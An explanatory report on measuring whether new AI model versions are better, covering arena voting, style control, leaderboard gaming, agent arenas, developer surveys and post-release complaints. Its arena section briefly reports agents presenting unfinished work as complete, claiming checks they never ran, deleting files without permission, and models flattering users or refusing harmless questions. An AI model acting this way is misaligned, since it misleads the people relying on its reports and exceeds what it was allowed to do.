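Ratings are also purely relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave every predicted win rate the same, so a rating can't show whether either answer was good enough. The "both are bad" button does record that. Chen and colleagues calculated that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have won about 78% of the time against a typical model from May 2023, a gap of roughly 220 points. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Models had improved a great deal relative to earlier ones, but visitors were no more likely to get an answer they found acceptable.

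Changes in who was voting do not explain this. The same voters became harsher about the same pairs of unchanged models, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. A 50-point gain may therefore not keep users happier for long.

### What voters reward besides usefulness

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of votes by having graduate students re-judge 160 of the comparisons. The students spent three to five minutes on each and looked up facts. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

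Errors of this kind make a better model's lead look smaller than it is. GPT-4 Turbo beat a small Llama 2 model in 81% of the original votes, but in 87% of one expert's judgements and 89% of the other's. Its lead on the rating scale is about 250 points based on the votes and 330 to 370 based on the experts' judgements. If an upgrade mainly makes answers more accurate, the ranking may not reflect all of the improvement.

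Voters can also prefer the worse answer because of how it looks. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing length or formatting, and sometimes requires knowledge that the voter came to the site to get.

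In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the difference between the two answers in length, and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. If $z$ stands for these differences and $\gamma$ for how much each one sways voters, the probability that $m$ wins becomes

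$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Suppose that $\gamma$ for length is 0.5 (an invented figure) and that one model always writes twice as much as its opponents. Length alone then adds 0.17 to the exponent, which is worth about 29 rating points. Without style control, the model's rating would include those points as if they reflected better content. The calculation can separate the effect of length from that of content because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt, even for the same model.

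Length mattered far more than the other three features. With style control on, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. These changes brought the ranking closer to the views of many users, who had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

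Style control can also overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and the adjustment then removes some real quality along with the padding. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and said that settling it would take experiments that randomly assign answer styles. The adjusted ranking works best as a check on the unadjusted one. If a new version leads the old one in both rankings, the style features that the software counts probably don't explain the lead, though other aspects of presentation might.

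Tone is harder to count than headers. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they extended the method to emojis and positive sentiment. But positive sentiment is an imperfect measure of flattery, because a cheerful answer may not flatter, and a model can flatter in sober prose by agreeing with a weak business plan. Flattery matters for upgrades because people can like it at first and then tire of it, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

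In July 2026 Arena began measuring accuracy separately from votes. AI agents with web search checked more than two million factual claims in answers from about 170,000 comparisons. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate on average. Newer models from nearly every company won more votes than their predecessors, but only OpenAI's became steadily more accurate. The Grok 4.1 models were much less accurate than the Grok 4 release before them, and Google's most accurate models were still the old Gemini 2.5 series. So a rise in arena rating from one version to the next is weak evidence that the new version is more accurate. Accuracy alone would also be a poor guide, because a model that says nothing informative makes no false claims. Arena's combined ranking gives accuracy a weight of 25% by default.

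### Models tuned for the vote

Some developers have built models to suit arena voters. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a second-place arena score that a different variant had earned. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons and added the released version to the site, where it ranked about 32nd.

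Anyone who downloaded the model because of its ranking would have got a different variant from the ranked one. The episode shows that developers can climb many places by tuning a model for votes. Nobody compared the two variants on work tasks, so it's unknown whether the custom one was worse at them.

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed data from two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many variants, see all the scores and publish only the best. Even if the variants were equally good, the published score would overstate their quality, because scores vary by chance and the company picks the highest.

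Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the leaderboard twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between its two entries. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena's rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointed out that the margins of error on the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since a 17-point gap means an expected win rate of only 52%, and each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But it also means readers shouldn't treat a 17-point lead as a real difference, and the ranks printed on leaderboards encourage them to.

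The two sides also disagreed about how much a company can gain by testing many variants. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested a boost of 50 to 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If luck is the only cause, a rough calculation gives a result closer to the lower figure. If a margin of error of 20 points means a standard deviation of about 10, the highest of 27 scores for identical models will be too high by about two standard deviations, or 20 points, on average. New votes after release then remove this error.

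Fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants. LMArena regards picking the variant that people prefer as a legitimate improvement, and for a chat product it may be one. But the variant voters like best may not be the most useful to a buyer. Singh and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained models on different amounts of arena data. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but results on other tasks improved little.

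LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model to judge responses, so the experiment provided no evidence about human votes. Later evidence from the company weakens that objection. Arena (2026) reported that it had trained an open image generator on five million of its votes, together with rewards based on written criteria, and that the model reached second place on its live image leaderboard. Training on votes therefore very probably helps a model win votes, although this model generated images rather than text and the written criteria may have contributed to the result.

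Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if they differ. Pre-release scores are preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw them. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which helps with a problem Singh and colleagues had raised, that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models while listing only 47 as retired. If Arena retires an old version before its successor arrives, users never compare the two directly, and the gap between their scores depends entirely on how each did against other models.

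### Arenas closer to work

Another limitation of general chat arenas, which no rule can fix, is that voters' questions may have little in common with the ones people ask at work. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Several newer arenas collect judgements while people do tasks closer to their jobs.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) collected votes inside a code editor. Programmers working on their own projects saw two suggested pieces of code and chose one. The ranking from 11,604 votes on ten models differed from those of both static benchmarks and chat arenas, which the researchers attributed to the different mix of tasks. Programmers have to work with the code they choose, at least for the next few minutes, so the vote has some consequences. But choices between suggestions of a few lines are weak evidence of how a model handles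 a job that takes an hour.

Reading code is a poor way to find out whether it works, so *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets voters run the programs before choosing between them. On Code Arena, Arena's own site for web development, visitors watch models build working web apps and judge how well the apps function, how easy they are to use and how closely they match the request (InfoQ, 2025). Code Arena started a new leaderboard without the votes from its predecessor, WebDev Arena, so an old model version's score on WebDev Arena can't be compared with a new version's score on Code Arena. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, each vote records the exact model version, which makes later comparisons between versions much easier.

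A voter who runs an app can notice a broken button that they would probably miss by reading the code, but running the app doesn't show whether the next developer will struggle to change the code. Hard-to-change code was one of the main reasons maintainers rejected patches in METR's study.

Arena no longer uses side-by-side votes for longer jobs. Since June 2026, its Agent Arena has given each user a single agent, running on a randomly chosen model, that can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena then extracts several signals from the session. Some come from the user, such as clicking a button to approve the result, praising or complaining about the work, and accepting or rejecting the agent's response to a correction (Arena calls this last signal steerability). Others are technical, such as how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command.

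For each signal, the score of model $k$ out of $K$ models is the average outcome $Y$ in its sessions minus the average across all models:

$$\tau_k = E[Y \mid k] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E[Y \mid j]$$

Arenas assign models to users at random, so a difference in outcomes is unlikely to come from one model having had easier tasks. In August 2026, Arena (2026) gave Opus 5 a combined score of +12.2% and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, +9.8%. These scores are comparable only if they come from the same date, because the average they are measured against changes whenever new models join.

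In November, Arena changed the scale to an index. The following figures for two pairs of model versions come from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers about a million sessions. All four models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Coding index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 | $13.43 | 26.7 minutes |
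| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19.1 minutes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,263 | 1,243 | $16.98 | 29.8 minutes |
| Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |

Both new versions scored higher on the index than their predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on task completion (the drop may be noise), so its gain came from the index's other signals: praise and complaints, steerability, and reliability with commands. It was also faster and less than half the price. Fable 5.2 did much better than Fable 5.1 on both the index and task completion, but took twice as long and cost twice as much.

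Of all the arenas, Agent Arena comes closest to recording whether a person got what they needed. But it still relies on people who visit a free site, and a user can approve work that later turns out to be wrong. Its sessions also run in Arena's own harness, while most professional programmers use a different one.

### How far the rankings agree

A static test built from an arena's own prompts can reproduce the arena's ranking almost exactly, even with a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena. Other benchmarks agree much less with arenas. Gutierrez and colleagues found that a plain average of five benchmarks was about as accurate as guessing at ordering pairs of large models by predicted preference. The gap between benchmarks and arenas therefore probably depends more on the tasks and the standard of judgement than on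 whether a person is present.

Rankings also change when tasks become longer or messier. *Computer Agent Arena* had people judge 12 agents that operate a computer by themselves, including on tasks with ambiguous instructions. It collected 2,201 votes and reported "striking ranking reversals" compared with static benchmarks.

The signals within Agent Arena agree fairly well. Twelve models are in the top 15 on both the coding index and task completion, and the rank correlation among those twelve is 0.89. Some agreement is inevitable because task completion is part of the index. The order of the four models in the table also fits Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which has Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, followed by GPT-6 Astra and then Fable 5.1. But Epoch's narrower software index put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, whereas Arena's users got slightly better results from GPT-6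 Astra. As with benchmarks, the rankings agree only on large differences.

A chat arena can show almost no improvement between models even when a test of longer work shows a large one. In 2026 Arena listed Anthropic's Fable 5 at 1,506 in its text arena and the older Opus 4.6 at 1,505, so voters would have preferred each about half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, though, Fable 5 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that both models in the arena comparison already answer most chat questions well enough that voters see little difference. Someone who uses a model for short questions could have skipped that upgrade, but someone who hands over whole projects would have missed a large improvement by relying on the chat ranking.

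Human votes take time to accumulate, so since July 2026 Arena has used automatic estimates, called AutoEval, for models that don't yet have enough votes (Arena, 2026). In the first days after a model's release, readers should check whether its rating comes from people.

### Which dispositions a vote can register

A vote on one or a few answers can reflect anything the voter sees in them, including whether the model explains itself clearly, keeps to a requested format, refuses a harmless question or lectures the user. These traits matter in daily work, and arenas measure them better than most benchmarks do. Voters can also reward traits that harm them, such as confidence in a wrong answer.

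The value of clarifying questions is harder to measure in an arena. If one model asks which of two databases the user means and the other guesses, only the second has given voters an answer to judge. The benefit of the question appears a turn later, and since conversations average 1.3 turns, many voters will already have chosen. An arena could therefore rank a new version lower for asking questions that would save its users an hour of rework.

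A voter can't judge how a model responds to correction until the model has made a mistake and the user has pointed it out. Agent Arena's steerability signal covers this. Its sessions have also revealed a related weakness that Arena calls "bluster", in which agents sometimes push back firmly against a user and then give way under a little more pressure. A voter who saw only a single answer could easily mistake that firmness for sound judgement.

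Honest reporting is harder still to measure, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain. Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, and a user who doesn't check may click "approve". Its Alignment Index, published in October 2026, compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and found agents that had deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Tests can be designed to provoke such behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions and pressure that mounts over several turns, designed to expose tendencies that single-turn tests miss.

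Other effects take weeks to appear. A developer may find in March that code an agent wrote in February is hard to extend, or notice after a month that she has stopped reading the agent's summaries because they leave too much out. Her arena vote can't reflect these problems, because she cast it during the original session and arenas don't collect a later one.

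## Using developer surveys

Surveys cover weeks or months of work instead of a single session, so developers can report problems they discover later, such as code that is hard to extend. Three organisations have run large surveys that ask programmers about AI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed them every year since 2011. DORA, a research programme now at Google that studies how teams build and release software, ran its survey from 2014 to 2025. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, runs a yearly survey and shorter ones in between.

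### Adoption and trust while scores rose

Models improved a great deal over this period, from 130 on Epoch AI's capabilities index for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but developers' opinions did not improve in the same way.

| Survey answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow: use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | new question |
| Stack Overflow: favourable view of AI tools | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
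| Stack Overflow: trust AI's accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | new question |
| Stack Overflow: distrust AI's accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | new question |
| TechTarget on DORA: use AI | – | 76% | 90% | no survey |
| TechTarget on DORA: little or no trust in AI | – | 39% | 30% | no survey |

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reported the figures for use and the fall in favourable views from 2024 to 2025. Tech.co's *Survey* reported the 2023 figure for favourable views and the drop in trust, and Tech Brew (2025) reported the rise in distrust. The 2025 survey had more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

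TechTarget (2025) reported that the share of DORA's respondents with little or no trust in AI fell by nine points between 2024 and 2025, while distrust in Stack Overflow's survey rose by 15. Both groups could use the same models in those two years, so we can't attribute either trend to the models alone. TechTarget still described trust problems as growing, because 70% of DORA's respondents trusted AI at least "somewhat" in 2025, compared with 87.9% who trusted it in 2024. But the 2024 figure must include people who trusted AI only a little, because adding it to the 39.2% who had little or no trust that year gives 127%.

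The neutral option that Stack Overflow added in 2025 can't explain much of the decline. Stack Overflow says the change redistributed some answers, but the share of people who neither trusted nor distrusted AI's accuracy fell from 26% to 21%, and the share with neither a favourable nor an unfavourable view fell from about 22% to 20%.

New users are a more plausible explanation. Suppose that 62 out of 100 developers use AI and 75% of them like it. A year later, another 17 have started using it, perhaps because their employers told them to, and only 30% of these newcomers like it. The share of users who like AI drops to 65%, although nobody has changed their mind and no model has become worse.

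People also use tools they don't trust. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) wrote in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that more than 80% of nearly 5,000 respondents believed AI had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. The Decoder reported that only 24% trusted it a lot or a great deal. A programmer can save time with code she doesn't trust if checking it takes less time than writing it, so asking about trust is a poor substitute for asking about usefulness.

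Developers' estimates of time saved can fall quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) described a survey by the software company Atlassian in which 26% of developers said AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Better models probably didn't cut the savings so sharply. Developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take, or the second survey may have reached people who had always saved less.

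### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed far fewer people between February and April 2026 but asked much more careful questions. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used AI agents for only seven months.

The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. METR measured value gain with three questions, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One question asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

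If last month's work would have taken two months without AI, a month without AI should produce about half the value. But METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to the questions about time and value. It had also expected people to ask for more copies than months, since sharing a job among several people makes it harder, but the answers showed no clear sign of that.

METR also asked people the same question about an earlier date and a later one. The median value gain was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The rise suggests that people felt models had become more useful. But they gave all three answers in one sitting, and someone who believes AI is improving will probably give rising numbers whatever happened in their own work. Asking them again in 2027 would at least test the forecast.

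METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. It gave responses penalty points for problems such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models in general, or dividing working time into shares that added up to at least 150%. It then removed the ten worst of 359 responses. About a third of respondents triggered no warnings, and the measures of value were moderately correlated. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a person who overestimates AI's help can do so on every question.

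Some respondents appear to have overestimated their gains in value. METR looked closely at seven who reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others, thought a fifth had probably described extra output rather than extra value, and had too little information to judge the last two.

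METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew about the organisation's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. That knowledge may have made their answers more accurate, or too cautious. Their work may also differ from other people's, or offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

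The sample is the survey's biggest weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 each on average, which may have attracted some people without strong views about AI. Even so, the respondents' medians may be far from those of technical workers in general.

### How the question changes the answer

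A speed question can produce a large number even when little has changed. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, and the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the other 90% of the week goes at its old pace, the speed gain for the week's tasks is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

But if the website hardly matters, the week is worth little more than before. People can also take the question to be about either the tasks they would have done without AI or the tasks they do now that they have it. Only the second reading includes the website. A new version of the AI that sped up only such side projects would therefore raise some respondents' answers, and an analyst could mistake this for a gain in usefulness that matched the benchmarks.

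Stack Overflow's trust question shows what happens when the options change. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from about a third the year before. The new figure adds together four answers:

- 48.0% trust AI when they can easily verify the output
- 16.3% trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions
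- 16.3% trust it for low-risk tasks only
- 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions

Someone who relies on AI only for low-risk tasks could reasonably have chosen "distrust" in 2025, but would count towards the 87% in 2026 without having changed their opinion. The share of respondents with favourable views is a better guide to the trend, and it rose by only about two points.

Even the share of developers who use AI is hard to compare between 2026 and earlier years, because Stack Overflow changed its survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked about tools or agents "in your role at work" and had respondents tick the kinds they used. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data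 had to define that group differently.

Developers can give inaccurate answers even to precise survey questions. JetBrains asked more than 15,000 developers what percentage of last month's code was written by agents, by themselves with some AI help, and by themselves alone. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%. Part of the excess comes from using the midpoints of broad answer ranges, but JetBrains had already discarded the least realistic responses. If developers can't divide up last month's code accurately, they will struggle to estimate how long it would have taken them without AI.

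### Why yearly surveys miss a change of version

Most of these questions don't mention a model version. Stack Overflow asks about "AI tools" and compares models only by company. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied in usage, and that slightly more respondents want to keep using Anthropic's models. A programmer who loved one Anthropic release and disliked the next has to give a single answer covering both.

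JetBrains asks about named products, which is closer to asking about a model, but the answers still depend on the product's harness and price as well. JetBrains surveyed more than 10,000 developers in January 2026, and *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reported that 91% of Claude Code's users were satisfied with it. They could have been satisfied with the model, the way the tool edits files, or the amount of use their subscription allowed. JetBrains suggests that OpenAI's Codex may attract experienced users because it has historically offered higher usage limits.

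Satisfaction scores can also stay high because unhappy users leave. For example, suppose a tool has 100 users, 91 of them satisfied. If a new version annoys 20 of those 91, 29 users are now dissatisfied. If 22 of those 29 switch to a competitor, 71 of the remaining 78 users are satisfied, which is still 91%. Developers switch tools quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July 2026, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12% and GitHub Copilot's from 29% to 21%.

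A yearly survey is also too slow. Anthropic's strongest public model went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between July and November 2026, so two yearly surveys could easily miss a version that was disappointing for two months. DORA has paused its survey. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that the team wants to move faster than a yearly cycle allows and is doing more observational research. Circei, whose company sells software for measuring developers' work, calls the decision defensible but regrets losing a comparison that didn't come from a vendor.

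Finally, each survey reaches different people. Stack Overflow had 30,903 responses in 2026, down from more than 49,000, and it recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. AI affects who sees those invitations, since 64% of respondents now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who rely most on AI may be the least likely to take part. With 14,428 answers to the question about favourable views, random error is about 0.4 percentage points, but this doesn't include any bias from who chose not to respond. The two-point rise in 2026 could be due entirely to a change in who responded.

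JetBrains advertised its January survey on Instagram, and on Zhihu in China, without mentioning AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. It also set quotas by region and weighted the results. These steps give a better snapshot of developers, but the survey doesn't follow individuals from one version to the next.

### What developers say they value

Surveys can reveal qualities that benchmark designers haven't thought to score. In Stack Overflow's 2026 results, the ability to check AI's work stands out. Nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify the output, and 93% consider it at least somewhat important that an answer cites its sources. They use AI mostly to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Far fewer (20%) use it to deploy or troubleshoot software that customers are using, where mistakes have serious consequences.

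A new version could solve more problems and still disappoint these people if its work became harder to check. The 93% figure calls for some caution because it includes 14% who called sources only "somewhat important", and the respondents came from a site that supplies many of those sources. They could also call a feature important without giving anything up. Asking people to choose between a model that cites its sources and one that answers faster would reveal more about the trade-offs they would make.

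### AI companies' surveys of their own staff

AI companies can survey their employees, who often use the company's models for demanding work, about a particular model. Anthropic has included staff surveys in the system cards (documents about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to METR, each survey had fewer than 20 respondents. A later survey, for Claude Mythos, was a Slack poll of 130 people.

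Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample of fewer than 20 people, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response, more than 5% of the total, as negative.

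METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended larger samples, finer answer options and questions about value instead of speed. It also suggested asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of people's work more objectively than the people doing it. Managers and developers can give different answers. In Atlassian's survey, for example, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

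### A survey that could detect a change

Despite these faults, METR argues that surveys are worth running. They are cheap, cover many kinds of work, are easy to run inside AI companies, and can provide information that no benchmark or trial could. Randomised trials are very expensive, and may become more so as the extra time people need to do the same tasks without AI grows. The practical problem is designing a survey that compares two versions.

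Such a survey should question the same people about both. Some people give high marks to everything and others to nothing, and these habits cancel out when each person's two ratings are compared. If ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $n$ people rate each version, the standard error of the difference between the average ratings is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Take a ten-point scale with $\sigma = 2$ and 200 people per version. If different people rate each version, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error is 0.20 points. If the same people rate both and $\rho$ is 0.7, it falls to 0.11. A drop of 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first survey and fairly clear in the second. The organisers should also keep track of people who stop using the tool, since they may be the ones the new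 version drove away.

Respondents should rate the old and new versions within the same few weeks, while they still have access to the old one, because users' standards rise over time. They also need to name the exact version, or let the organisers look it up, and record the harness, the reasoning setting and the price they pay. Otherwise, a higher rating could reflect a cheaper subscription rather than a better model.

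The questions should concern a recent piece of work, because people may answer "How much does AI help you?" with their general opinion of AI. Respondents could pick the last task they finished with each version of the model, describe it in a sentence and say how much of the output they had to change before using it. Separate questions could cover whether they got a clarifying question when their request was unclear, whether the model changed anything they hadn't asked it to, and whether its account of what it had done matched what they found when they checked. A single overall rating might not change if the output improves but these answers get worse.

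A developer survey has to be short. Many of METR's participants complained of survey fatigue, and fewer than half of the respondents to Stack Overflow's 103-question survey answered the question about their view of AI. Ten questions about two recent tasks would fit on a page.

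## Judging complaints after a release

Complaints come quickly and often name the version, so they can reveal problems that a yearly survey would miss. But someone who says a new version is worse is comparing two experiences, often weeks apart and on different tasks. The product around the model may also have changed, so users whose work has become harder may be mistaken about the cause.

### Six explanations for one complaint

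A familiar assistant may start giving worse answers because the model has different weights, or because the product runs the same weights with a different harness, different default settings or faulty servers. Most users can't tell which has happened. Programmers can tell more easily, because they can connect their own software to a named version of the model through the vendor's API (application programming interface), which bypasses most of the harness.

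| Explanation | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model's behaviour changed | Old and new versions give different results on the same prompts in the same harness, and the difference lasts for weeks |
| The harness or a default setting changed | Trouble starts with a product update; people using the same version through the API don't have it; restoring the old setting cures it |
| The servers had a fault | Identical requests give good and bad answers; some providers or regions escape; trouble starts and stops suddenly, sometimes in old models too |
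| Old prompts no longer fit | Trouble disappears when users delete or rewrite instructions they wrote for an earlier version |
| The tasks needed no more capability | Both versions do routine work acceptably, and the new one does better on harder work |
| Expectations or attachment shaped the judgement | Complaints grow about a version that hasn't changed, or the preference for the old version vanishes in a blind comparison |

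Several of these explanations can be true at once. Attachment to the old version also needs care, because a person who likes its manner will probably still prefer it in a blind comparison. The new version is then less useful to that person, whatever its benchmark score. A preference comes from the name or from memory only if it disappears in that comparison.

### A security product that stopped improving

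In March 2025 a founder of a start-up that used AI models to find security flaws in companies' code reported that upgrading to new models had almost stopped helping. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had brought a large improvement. The next two Claude releases brought a small gain and then a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the firm's internal benchmark or to its developers' ability to find new bugs. Founders in other industries reported the same pattern.

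This is better evidence than most complaints because the firm tried successive models in one product and looked at results, but it has two weaknesses. First, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had quickly brought the internal benchmark close to its maximum, which left later models little room to score higher, although that can't explain why developers found no more bugs with them. Second, the firm had built its product around older models, so its prompts may not have suited newer ones. An engineer who saw the same pattern in similar work elsewhere suspected that OpenAI's reasoning models needed different prompts, which the engineer's team hadn't yet worked on. Rewriting the prompts for each model and running the tests again would have shown whether old prompts were the cause.

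The founder suspected that AI companies had trained on benchmark answers, but that probably wasn't the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better than its predecessor on unpublished questions, scoring 53% to its predecessor's 44% in the search company Kagi's tests in February 2025. But those questions were short, self-contained puzzles, and the start-up needed a model to understand a large body of code and judge which flaws mattered.

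The models were also less useful because they inconsistently followed the firm's instruction to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a running service. A smarter model that did the same would still overwhelm security staff with false alarms. The other engineer's team reduced false alarms by changing the harness so that the model had to supply an input that made the program reach the suspect line. A separate check confirmed that it did.

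Nobody established how much each cause contributed. But progress didn't stall everywhere, since the maintainers in METR's later study found many more acceptable patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with higher benchmark scores than OpenAI's earlier models, and many users disliked it. Some of the first users were judging a broken product. GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a switch to send each prompt to either a faster model or a slower one that reasoned for longer. The day after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the switch had failed for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Fixing the switch would help those users without changing the models' weights.

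When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, a decision it later reversed. Users' campaign against the removal showed that some people preferred the older model's manner, but it is poor evidence that GPT-5 was less capable. To find out how much of the preference came from the model's manner and how much from attachment to a familiar companion, researchers would have had to give the campaigners both models without labels.

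Programmers had reasons to be happier with GPT-5. In September, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, described it as the first model from outside Anthropic since Claude 3.5 came out in June 2024 to feel truly competitive with Claude for writing code. Goedecke's later change of mind also suggests that programmers had reasons to be happier.

### Claude's serving faults in 2025

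During the same weeks, users complained that Claude had become worse, and some accused Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. The complaints at first seemed to reflect normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic then found three separate faults in the systems that ran its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

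The timing fits these faults well. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. A change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then raised the affected share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August.

Even those percentages could explain a wave of complaints, because people send many requests. If faults occurred at random, someone who sent 20 requests would have had about a 15% chance of encountering at least one at the early rate ($1 - 0.992^{20} \approx 0.15$) and a 97% chance at the peak. If faults kept affecting the same people, fewer users would have encountered one, but each of them would have encountered more. These figures are upper limits on how many users saw a problem, because an affected request could still produce a good answer.

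Some users could truthfully say that nothing was wrong. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, a service that gives businesses access to Claude, Anthropic counted fewer than 0.0004% of requests as wrongly routed. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that one fault also affected Claude Opus 3, which was well over a year old, so that fault can't have come from training a new model.

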